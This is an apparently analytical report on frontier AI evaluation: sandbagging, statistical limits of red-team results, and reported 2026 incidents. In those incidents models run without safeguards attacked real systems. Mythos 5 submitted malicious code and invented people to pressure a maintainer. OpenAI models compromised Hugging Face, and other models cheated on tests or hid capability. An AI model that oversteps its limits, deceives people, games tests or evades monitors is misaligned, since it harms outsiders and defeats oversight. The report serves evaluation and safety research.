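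Models can also learn from material in the prompt during a task. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model that fails every part of a dangerous task might learn the missing skills this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the worst behaviour that evaluators find as a lower bound on the worst possible harm.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a version of this limit for evaluators who judge a model only by its replies. Suppose a model can tell a working recipe from one with a subtle flaw, but the evaluator can't. The model can answer as though it saw no difference, and the evaluator will see the same replies as from a model that sees none. A model can't fake a distinction it doesn't see, because it has to treat the two inputs alike, and an evaluator who can tell them apart will notice if the test includes both. An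 evaluator can therefore learn from replies alone that a model draws a distinction, but can conclude that it doesn't only by assuming that the model is cooperating.

Training can get around this limit, as it did with the password-locked models, because it changes the model itself.

### Turning failures into an upper bound

In a Redwood Research post, Joshua Clymer sets out what an evaluator would have to show before failed attempts to elicit dangerous behaviour could put an upper bound on risk. Clymer separates two tasks that evaluators often combine. One is to bound what human adversaries could get out of a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a scaffold. The other is to bound what the model might do on its own if real use brings out behaviour that the test didn't.

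To bound what human adversaries could do with a model, an evaluator mainly compares their numbers and resources with the red team's. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more members and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. It has less skill than the whole open-source community, but it can use any better scaffold that this community publishes. The evaluator then has to repeat the test as methods improve. Governments are much harder to compare because, as Barnett and Thiergart note, information about what states can do is classified.

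Bounding the model itself takes three steps:

1. The evaluator lists every way in which the model might underperform.
2. The evaluator shows that training acts against each of them.
3. The evaluator shows that this training actually removes them.

Clymer's list for the first step includes sandbagging and an aversion to harm that survives helpful-only training. It also includes imitation of humans, which could hold a model back on tasks it could do better another way. Nobody can be sure that such a list is complete.

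The second step is fairly easy for widespread behaviour. A model that is averse to harm in a weapons test will probably show the same aversion to some of the dangerous requests in helpful-only training. But a model might sandbag on only a few important tasks. The evaluator can then train the model on some examples of the dangerous task and test it on others. Suppose the evaluator splits ten examples at random into two equal halves. If the model sandbags on just one, there is a 50% chance that example is in the test half, where training never acts on it directly. Choosing training tasks that closely resemble the test tasks reduces this risk, but then training may teach the ability instead of revealing it.

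A model may also be able to recognise its own writing. It could then copy human demonstrations during training and go back to sandbagging when it writes an answer itself. One proposed remedy is to insert human passages into the model's text at irregular points, so the model can't predict whether it or a human will write the next word.

The third step fails if training doesn't penalise the underperformance. People can't demonstrate a superhuman answer and may not recognise one when grading. Even below superhuman level, a model's best methods may differ from a person's. In one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts, so training them to copy the experts might have made them worse.

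Training may not remove rare underperformance, even with good grading. If a model sandbags on one training task in 1,000, correcting this hardly changes its average result, although that one task may be the dangerous one. A model might also have abilities that training can't bring out, such as learning a job over a month, because developers have no good way to train on such long tasks. Clymer also mentions that a model could deliberately interfere with training, but considers this speculative and thinks it would require very advanced abilities.

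Evaluators can try out the whole procedure on password-locked models, but such a trial can't cover an ability that nobody knows how to elicit.

A developer could skip this training by showing that sandbagging is unlikely. Clymer suggested three kinds of evidence: the model can't work out how to sandbag, its scores fit the trend of earlier models, and it does better on easy questions than on hard ones. The first was plausible when models could barely reason about deception, but it is much weaker now that researchers have seen models deliberately fail tests.

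### Zero successes in 300 attempts

Even if a model performs as well as it can, a test can miss a rare success. Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts to get a dangerous answer and every one fails. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit for p of about 1%.

When no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect, medical researchers use the shortcut 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it and warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment doesn't cause the effect.

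A limit of 1% leaves room for a lot of harm. If the true rate is 0.01%, or one in 10,000, all 300 attempts will fail 97% of the time, but a million attempts will produce about 100 successes. The table shows the chance of a clean record for different rates and test sizes:

| True success rate | 300 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | Expected successes in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
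| 1% | 5% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 12% | almost 0% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 81% | 37% | 100 |
| 0.001% | 99.7% | 98% | 90% | 10 |

None of the eight public test sets that Kaur (2026) examines in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* has more than 2,100 prompts, but Kaur argues against dismissing clean results, because they are strong evidence about common failures. If a system gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the odds that its harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. The same result is much weaker evidence about rarer failures, since it raises the odds of a 0.05% rate over a 0.1% rate by a factor of only 1.3.

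These calculations assume independent attempts, but test prompts are often variations on a few templates. Suppose the 300 prompts come from 30 templates with ten versions each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The prompts then carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, by a standard approximation that Kaur uses, and the upper limit rises to 1.9%.

Developers don't always publish enough to make even this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% doesn't show that there were no successes unless the developer gives the number of trials or explains the rounding. It could mean 0 successes in 20 trials, which leaves an upper limit of 14%, or 2 in 500, which rounds to 0%. Developers also count successes differently. The Gemini report examined in the paper counted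 a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded, so the number of challenges isn't the number of independent attempts.

More attempts of the same kind can't show what a different method would achieve. If all 300 attempts use plain English, the 1% limit applies only to similar plain English requests. The results would be the same even if an untried jailbreak worked every time.

Evaluators can at least check whether their methods would have found the capability in a model known to have it. Kaur calls this a positive control. Suppose a red-team campaign detects the capability in 90% of dangerous models and gives a false positive for 10% of safe ones. A campaign that finds nothing then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the false positive rate is 85%, the same result divides the odds by only 1.5. The campaign counts as a single trial even if it includes hundreds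 of prompts, because each prompt builds on earlier results. A positive control gives false reassurance if the model under test sandbags and the control model does not.

Failed attempts to elicit a harmful answer can provide more information than a count of zero successes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a model was to give a particular harmful answer to each prompt, even when it normally refused. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of prompts, so they fitted a curve to the ten highest values and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. Using 900 prompts, they predicted the highest probability among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse forecasts. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover attackers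 who adapt to the model.

Many dangerous tasks take several steps, and what evaluators can conclude from a test with no successes then depends on what happens after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalyse a 2024 test of two Gemini models on a four-step task. Evaluators started each model ten times from the beginning of each step, and each model failed all 40 attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts a model could make in real use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

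If every failure sends the model back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and the record covers up to 185 attempts at individual steps. If the model keeps its progress, it needs four successes in total, and the record covers only ten attempts. A hacker who keeps control of each computer after breaking into it is closer to the second case. Both figures assume that the model is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than it was in the test, which the test can't confirm.

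### Do safety margins make up for missing evidence?

Since an upper bound depends on many assumptions, developers can add a safety margin by showing that the model also fails at much easier tasks. If a model can't find a simple flaw in a program after fine-tuning, a somewhat better scaffold probably won't let it break into a bank.

Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can rely on such margins as models improve. A developer may treat a weaker ability as a warning, expecting a model to acquire it well before the dangerous one. But the gap may be smaller than expected, so that a model acquires both abilities between two tests. Both could also appear together, for instance because a new elicitation method improves both. Project Naptime's new scaffold added 66 percentage points with a single attempt per task, so a margin of 60 points would have been too small.

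Repeated testing partly addresses this objection. If the weights are secure, the developer can test a released model again whenever elicitation improves, and withdraw it if the results are bad. The margin then has to cover only the improvements that attackers might make before the next test. For an open-weight model, the margin has to cover every later improvement, because the developer can't take the weights back.

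The two sides partly agree about misuse of a closed model. Clymer proposes comparing how well evaluators and attackers can elicit the model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess the risk if they were better at this than the attackers, but they think current evaluations fall well short.

The objection is stronger for models that might act on their own. Such a model could show more ability when acting for itself than any evaluator can elicit, and it could cause harm during training or internal use, before pre-release testing. Repeating a test doesn't help if the model hides the same ability each time. The evaluator then has to rely on Clymer's three steps, which are hardest to establish for a model that sandbags selectively.

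A margin also disappears once a model can do the task. Clymer and colleagues expect any system that could automate half of all cognitive work to have some dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself across the internet and earning enough money to keep running. Anthropic has already reached this point with known biological weapons and relies on its safeguards there.

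## What does testing without safeguards cost?

Evaluators who switch off a language model's safeguards have no formula for the damage it might do, unlike an engineer who adds a test signal to a reactor and can limit how much it will disturb the temperature. In July 2026, three organisations discovered that models in such tests had acted against real people or real computer systems.

### Internet on, filters off

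The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into to find a hidden piece of data. In late July it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an older one. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately let the models use the open internet, because a human attacker could, and ran them with the developers' cyber filters off, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. Both choices were common practice.

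In 10 of the runs, a model took unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases people's caution narrowly prevented it.

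Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These rates are rough, partly because some models reused accounts that earlier ones had left online, so the runs weren't independent. The other five models never did it in 44 runs combined, but that is only about nine runs each, and a model with nine clean runs could still have a true rate of up to 28%.

The activity went on from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI gives several causes:

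- The models kept looking for a way to finish a very hard task. In some runs, faulty instructions led them to believe that no solution existed within the rules, although others misbehaved with correct instructions.
- Nobody had told the models what they must not do on the internet. AISI hadn't thought this necessary for models with alignment training.
- No monitor was watching the runs as they happened.
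- AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models, and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

There had been some warning. A week before the discovery, AISI had published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), it reports that it tightened internet access controls, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. It then resumed most of its testing.

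### Replaying the incident

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the model from submitting the code. They took the model's summary of its own work from just before the submission, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

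With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25. Yet after only about four additions, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person if the researchers asked it directly. Evaluators therefore can't reliably predict what a model will do in the middle of a long task from its answers about what is allowed.

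The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, again with the cyber filters off, and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
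| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it identified practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same propensity might have gone ahead. Limited ability hides a bad tendency here, which is the reverse of the problem with refusals, which hide ability. Opus 4.8's score may also be too low, because it ran out of room to reason in 153 of its 200 runs.

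Simulation protected outsiders but made the results harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. They still advise evaluators to take misbehaviour seriously when a model says its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 had also said that a real person was simulated.

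### Two tests that should have been offline

OpenAI's incident began with hacking tests on its own models. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyber tasks and ran them without the filters, system prompts and automatic review of actions that protect its public products. Unlike AISI, OpenAI meant to keep the models off the internet.

The containment failed, and the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the models took from 9 to 13 July. The models reached five customer datasets, internal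 credentials and a database. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it shipped, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. An internal team had seen early signs in May, but the people who led the response to a related problem in early July had not understood the significance of those signs. OpenAI had programs that check the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misconduct, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

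OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and paused some of its training while it improved security. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The tests therefore caused a long delay to the company's own research, on top of the harm to Hugging Face.

The third case involved Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking abilities for AI companies before release. One of its scenarios asked a model to help a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company's invented name happened to match a real web domain. OpenAI (2026) adds that Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real site and got into its database, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

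Irregular disabled the test, reviewed its logs and notified those affected. It thinks the incident reveals little about the models' abilities, because the site lacked common protections and most leading models could easily have exploited it.

Anthropic found four incidents in tests built by a single evaluation partner. The partner's instructions described a simulation without internet access, and the cyber safeguards were off, as is standard for such tests. To look for more cases, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan. It found no others as severe.

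### A hundredfold difference

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on the same set of hacking tasks. OpenAI found that a model can do this less than a hundredth as often when it runs with the system prompt and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. For example, a model that tried this in 5% of runs without them could try it in less than 0.05% of runs with them.

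A test without safeguards may therefore measure capability well but be a poor guide to how the released system behaves. Anyone who used the bare model's misconduct rate to predict ChatGPT's could be wrong by a factor of 100. That factor is the maximum reduction, so the average may be smaller. It also applies to a single kind of misconduct, in a test that OpenAI designed after seeing that misconduct.

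The higher rate is still the relevant one for anyone who runs a model without those protections, including the developer's own researchers, outside evaluators, and anyone who steals the weights. AISI similarly concludes from the summer's incidents that harm can come from models working inside a laboratory as well as from misuse by the public.

Production safeguards also make a bad tendency much harder to detect. If the behaviour occurs in 5% of runs, an evaluator needs 59 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it occurs in 0.05% of runs, the evaluator needs about 6,000. A developer that tested only the public version might never learn how the model behaves without its usual instructions, and would then be unprepared for that behaviour in internal tests.

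It would help to know how much of the reduction comes from the system prompt and how much from the software. If most of it comes from a few sentences about staying within the task, evaluators could include them in a capability test and lose very little. If the software works mainly by limiting the model's tools, keeping the software would hide some abilities the test is meant to measure.

### What AISI learned in December

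AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from such tests on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. The range is a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, while GPT-6.2 Astra did in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra broke in 11 times, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth run, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports.

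The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the models' cyber safeguards were off, that no security team was defending the network, and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

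The December result is some evidence that both Astra models belong at "Critical" on OpenAI's cybersecurity risk scale. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Breaking into Zero Energy resembles the second criterion fairly closely, apart from the absent defenders and the head start. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", and said in August that it could not rule out "Critical" for the forthcoming Astra.

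With the safeguards on, AISI might have missed the change from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded on the range, to Astra, which always did. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of Astra's runs on the range had a 91.5% chance of ending in a refusal and otherwise succeeded, twelve runs would produce about one success on average. There would be a 34% chance of no successes, the same result as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

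An earlier test had suggested that Astra was less capable. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not show this ability against fully hardened ones. Both results can be right because the targets differed, but anyone who took the September result as an upper bound would have underestimated the model's performance on Zero Energy.

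Irregular also found that Astra was barely better at evasion than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 52% compared with 51%. AISI's range had no active defenders, so the December test did not measure this skill. Testing on a range with active defenders would show how much that matters.

The result also gives defenders, including those who will never use these models, some time to prepare. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. Earlier this year, AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap persists, attackers will have a model like Astra within months and will be able to remove its safeguards.

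### Containment instead of refusals

Testing "without safeguards" can mean removing restraints on the model, such as refusal training, cyber filters and system prompts, which influence what it tries to do. It can also mean removing restraints around the model, such as network limits, restricted permissions and monitoring, which determine how far its actions can reach. To measure capability, evaluators have to remove most of the restraints on the model, but they can keep many of those around it. AISI loosened both in July. OpenAI and Irregular intended to loosen only the restraints on the model, but the ones around it then failed.

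Strong containment can replace refusals. The evaluator gets evidence by letting the model attempt any action, and the test environment keeps the effects from spreading beyond it. AISI (2026) now holds that this environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Complete isolation offers the most protection but is the least realistic. Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so a scenario without it is a poorer guide to what they could do. A model may fail only because it can't download a common tool. A model can also recognize a closed environment as a test. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators.

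AISI compromises by controlling network access in detail and requiring a justification for each use of the internet. For example, an evaluator might allow downloads from an approved list and block everything else. The test loses little realism if an attacker would need the internet only for tools. Evaluators can't learn from it whether a model could deceive a stranger into running its code, but they couldn't ethically test that on strangers anyway.

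Isolation also has to work, and OpenAI's sandbox failed even though the company had tested and validated it. Irregular's problem was simpler, and it now recommends rechecking every invented domain name before each run, because people constantly register new domains. For tests with reduced safeguards, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian government's guidance, also recommends limiting the model's permissions, giving it credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. Expiring credentials and shutdown drills hardly affect what a model can show in a test, though tight permissions might.

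Live monitoring also preserves realism, since it interferes only when the model goes out of bounds. That is hard to recognise in a hacking test because the permitted actions look like attacks too, and Irregular found that existing monitors flag most of them. Irregular's incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would produce about 100 false alarms for every real incident. Irregular usually has only two or three days to complete thousands of simulations, so its staff can't investigate many alerts. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

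A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can miss an incident if faulty reasoning makes the model's actions seem justified. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that its monitor would probably have missed one incident for this reason. Evaluators can partly avoid this by also checking which systems the model contacts.

Another remedy is to use tasks that have a solution. Before the Hugging Face incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the models discussed with each other during the incident, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Removing unsolved tasks would make a test safer, but a test with only solved tasks can't show that a new model has surpassed all the earlier ones. AISI now checks that its tasks are solvable by the intended route, yet Zero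 Energy was informative partly because nobody had built a route into it.

OpenAI is instead trying to reward models in training for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should make hard tests less dangerous without removing the hard tasks. But a model that fails a test may then also have done so because it gave up on something it could have done.

Clear instructions are the easiest remedy. An explicit instruction reduced Mythos 5's attacks from 25 in 25 replays to three in 25. A 12% chance of an attack on a real person would still be far too high, and the Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

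Each of these layers takes money and skilled staff, which not every outside evaluator has. After the July incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards.

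## Who gets access to the unrestricted model?

A developer can switch off its own safeguards whenever it has a safe place to run a test, but an outside evaluator has to ask the developer for access to the unrestricted model. The developer decides which version the evaluator gets, for how long, and often what the evaluator may publish. As a result, outsiders may have very little evidence about a model even when its developer has plenty.

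### What each level of access can show

A developer can offer evaluators a helpful-only version of a model with the filters off while keeping its inner workings secret. The evaluators then have an unrestricted model but only black-box access, the shallowest of the three levels of access that Charnock and colleagues distinguish.

| Access | What the developer may provide | What an evaluator can find out |
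|---|---|---|
| None before release | Only the public product, once it is out | What customers can get from the model |
| Black-box | A helpful-only version, copies from earlier in training, the full written reasoning, a switch for the filters | Whether a failure came from a refusal or a filter |
| Grey-box | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, the probability of each word, a view of some internal activity, the filters' verdicts | How much ability further training brings out, and how likely a rare answer is |
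| White-box | The power to change internal activity, fine-tuning towards any goal, the filters themselves | Whether the model has abilities or tendencies that its replies never reveal |

Black-box access to a helpful-only version would be enough to distinguish Model A, which could answer but refused, from Model B, which couldn't answer. Such access could still miss the hidden ability of a password-locked model, which researchers recovered by fine-tuning. The probes that exposed fake harmful answers need at least grey-box access because they read a model's internal activity. Steering a model away from test awareness requires white-box access because it changes that activity.

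Seeing a model's probabilities can also greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only read replies needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see the probability of each successive word can multiply them to get the answer's probability in a single pass, though only for that exact wording.

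Evaluators also need information about the model. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds: what went into the training data, how the developer will deploy the model, what its own tests found, and which safeguards it uses. If a developer reveals that it removed virology papers from the training data, a low virology score is more likely to reflect ignorance. Full reports of internal tests can show whether the developer ran them only with safeguards on. A developer may instead share as little as the answer to one yes-or-no question, as when OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.

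Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time would allow deeper tests, but it would require more work from the developer's staff and might delay a release. The model can also change during a long test, so evaluators may get detailed results for a version that the developer never releases.

Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators more access when the stakes are higher. Black-box access and basic information might be enough for a minor update. Grey-box access would suit a large jump in capability, and white-box access would suit an even larger jump or a release decision that depends on outside evaluators' results. But a developer may not know how large the jump is until someone has tested the model thoroughly.

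### What the European code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, information and time for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues complain that it doesn't specify what access this means in practice. They say "appropriate" can refer to best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and match these standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. The matching is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. The Code is more specific about time, with a guideline of 20 business days.

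In the opening statement of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting describe the chapter as one way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must still meet those obligations some other way. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations.

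Companies that sign commit to a full risk assessment, at a minimum before they put a model on the market. They also recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. That exception should be hard to use for a leading model, because a model's failure on a test rarely rules out a capability. If Charnock and colleagues' matching is right, outside evaluators of leading models should often get grey-box access, including fine-tuning.

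Enforcement depends on people who can judge whether a developer's tests were good enough. The drafters wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments in frontier AI.

### What METR received in 2026

METR (2026) had unusually good access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It received the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. It still couldn't get a reliable measurement, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

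METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of work for a human expert) at which it succeeds half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
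| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Refusals cause a similar scoring problem. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR therefore relied partly on the developer's own evidence, even though it was an outside evaluator with an unrestricted model.

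OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says they checked it for confidential information and that their review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR had freer access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them hard to shut down. Testing a released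 model would have missed much of this risk, which also depends on a company's monitoring and on models the public never sees.

None of the four companies could veto the report, but each could redact non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. Companies could also leave unannounced at any point before they approved the release of their information, so readers would not have known if one with bad results had left. METR says it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to preserve its working relationships.

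### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, the leaders of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside a company long before release, and the amount of damage depends on whether staff monitor the model and respond to warnings. Evaluation awareness is another reason not to rely only on tests of the finished model.

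An outside evaluator can also check evidence that a developer can't publish, for example by reading confidential training records and reporting only whether they support the company's claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around attempts to confirm or refute specific safety claims. It warns that these evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

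More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged staff, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders. A company could redact findings only through a time-limited process, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Evaluators would also need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and from losing their funding over unwelcome findings. OpenAI published its own principles a few days later, which include time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

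On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups. Their work mostly concerns how models behave and whether safeguards would catch misconduct, so it bears more on "will not" and "is prevented" than on "cannot". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of most of the assignments:

| Group | What it will examine |
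|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misconduct during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases its monitors may have missed |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models, to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and fix training runs |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |

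Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw reasoning. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. These terms meet some of the forum's conditions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and can bring disputes directly to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

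Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models. An internal research model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident, so this restriction covers the kind of model outsiders now have most reason to worry about. The safety committee will receive the complete findings, but the public will have to rely on the committee to act on them.

Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and plans two public reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is better than an evaluator leaving without explanation, because readers at least know where evidence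 is missing.

Critics say the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

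By 4 December, Apollo itself was complaining. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". That narrow scope matters for one of the four claims Apollo set out to check, that "models have not attempted subversion during internal use", because finding no subversion in one part of one training run is very little evidence about the rest.

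Access to employees is less useful if they are afraid to talk. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their dismissal from OpenAI's safety staff has made former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts as they used to. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. The letter gives only their side of the dispute, but if they are right, evaluators who need employees to point out blind spots have reason to worry.

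### The case against wide access

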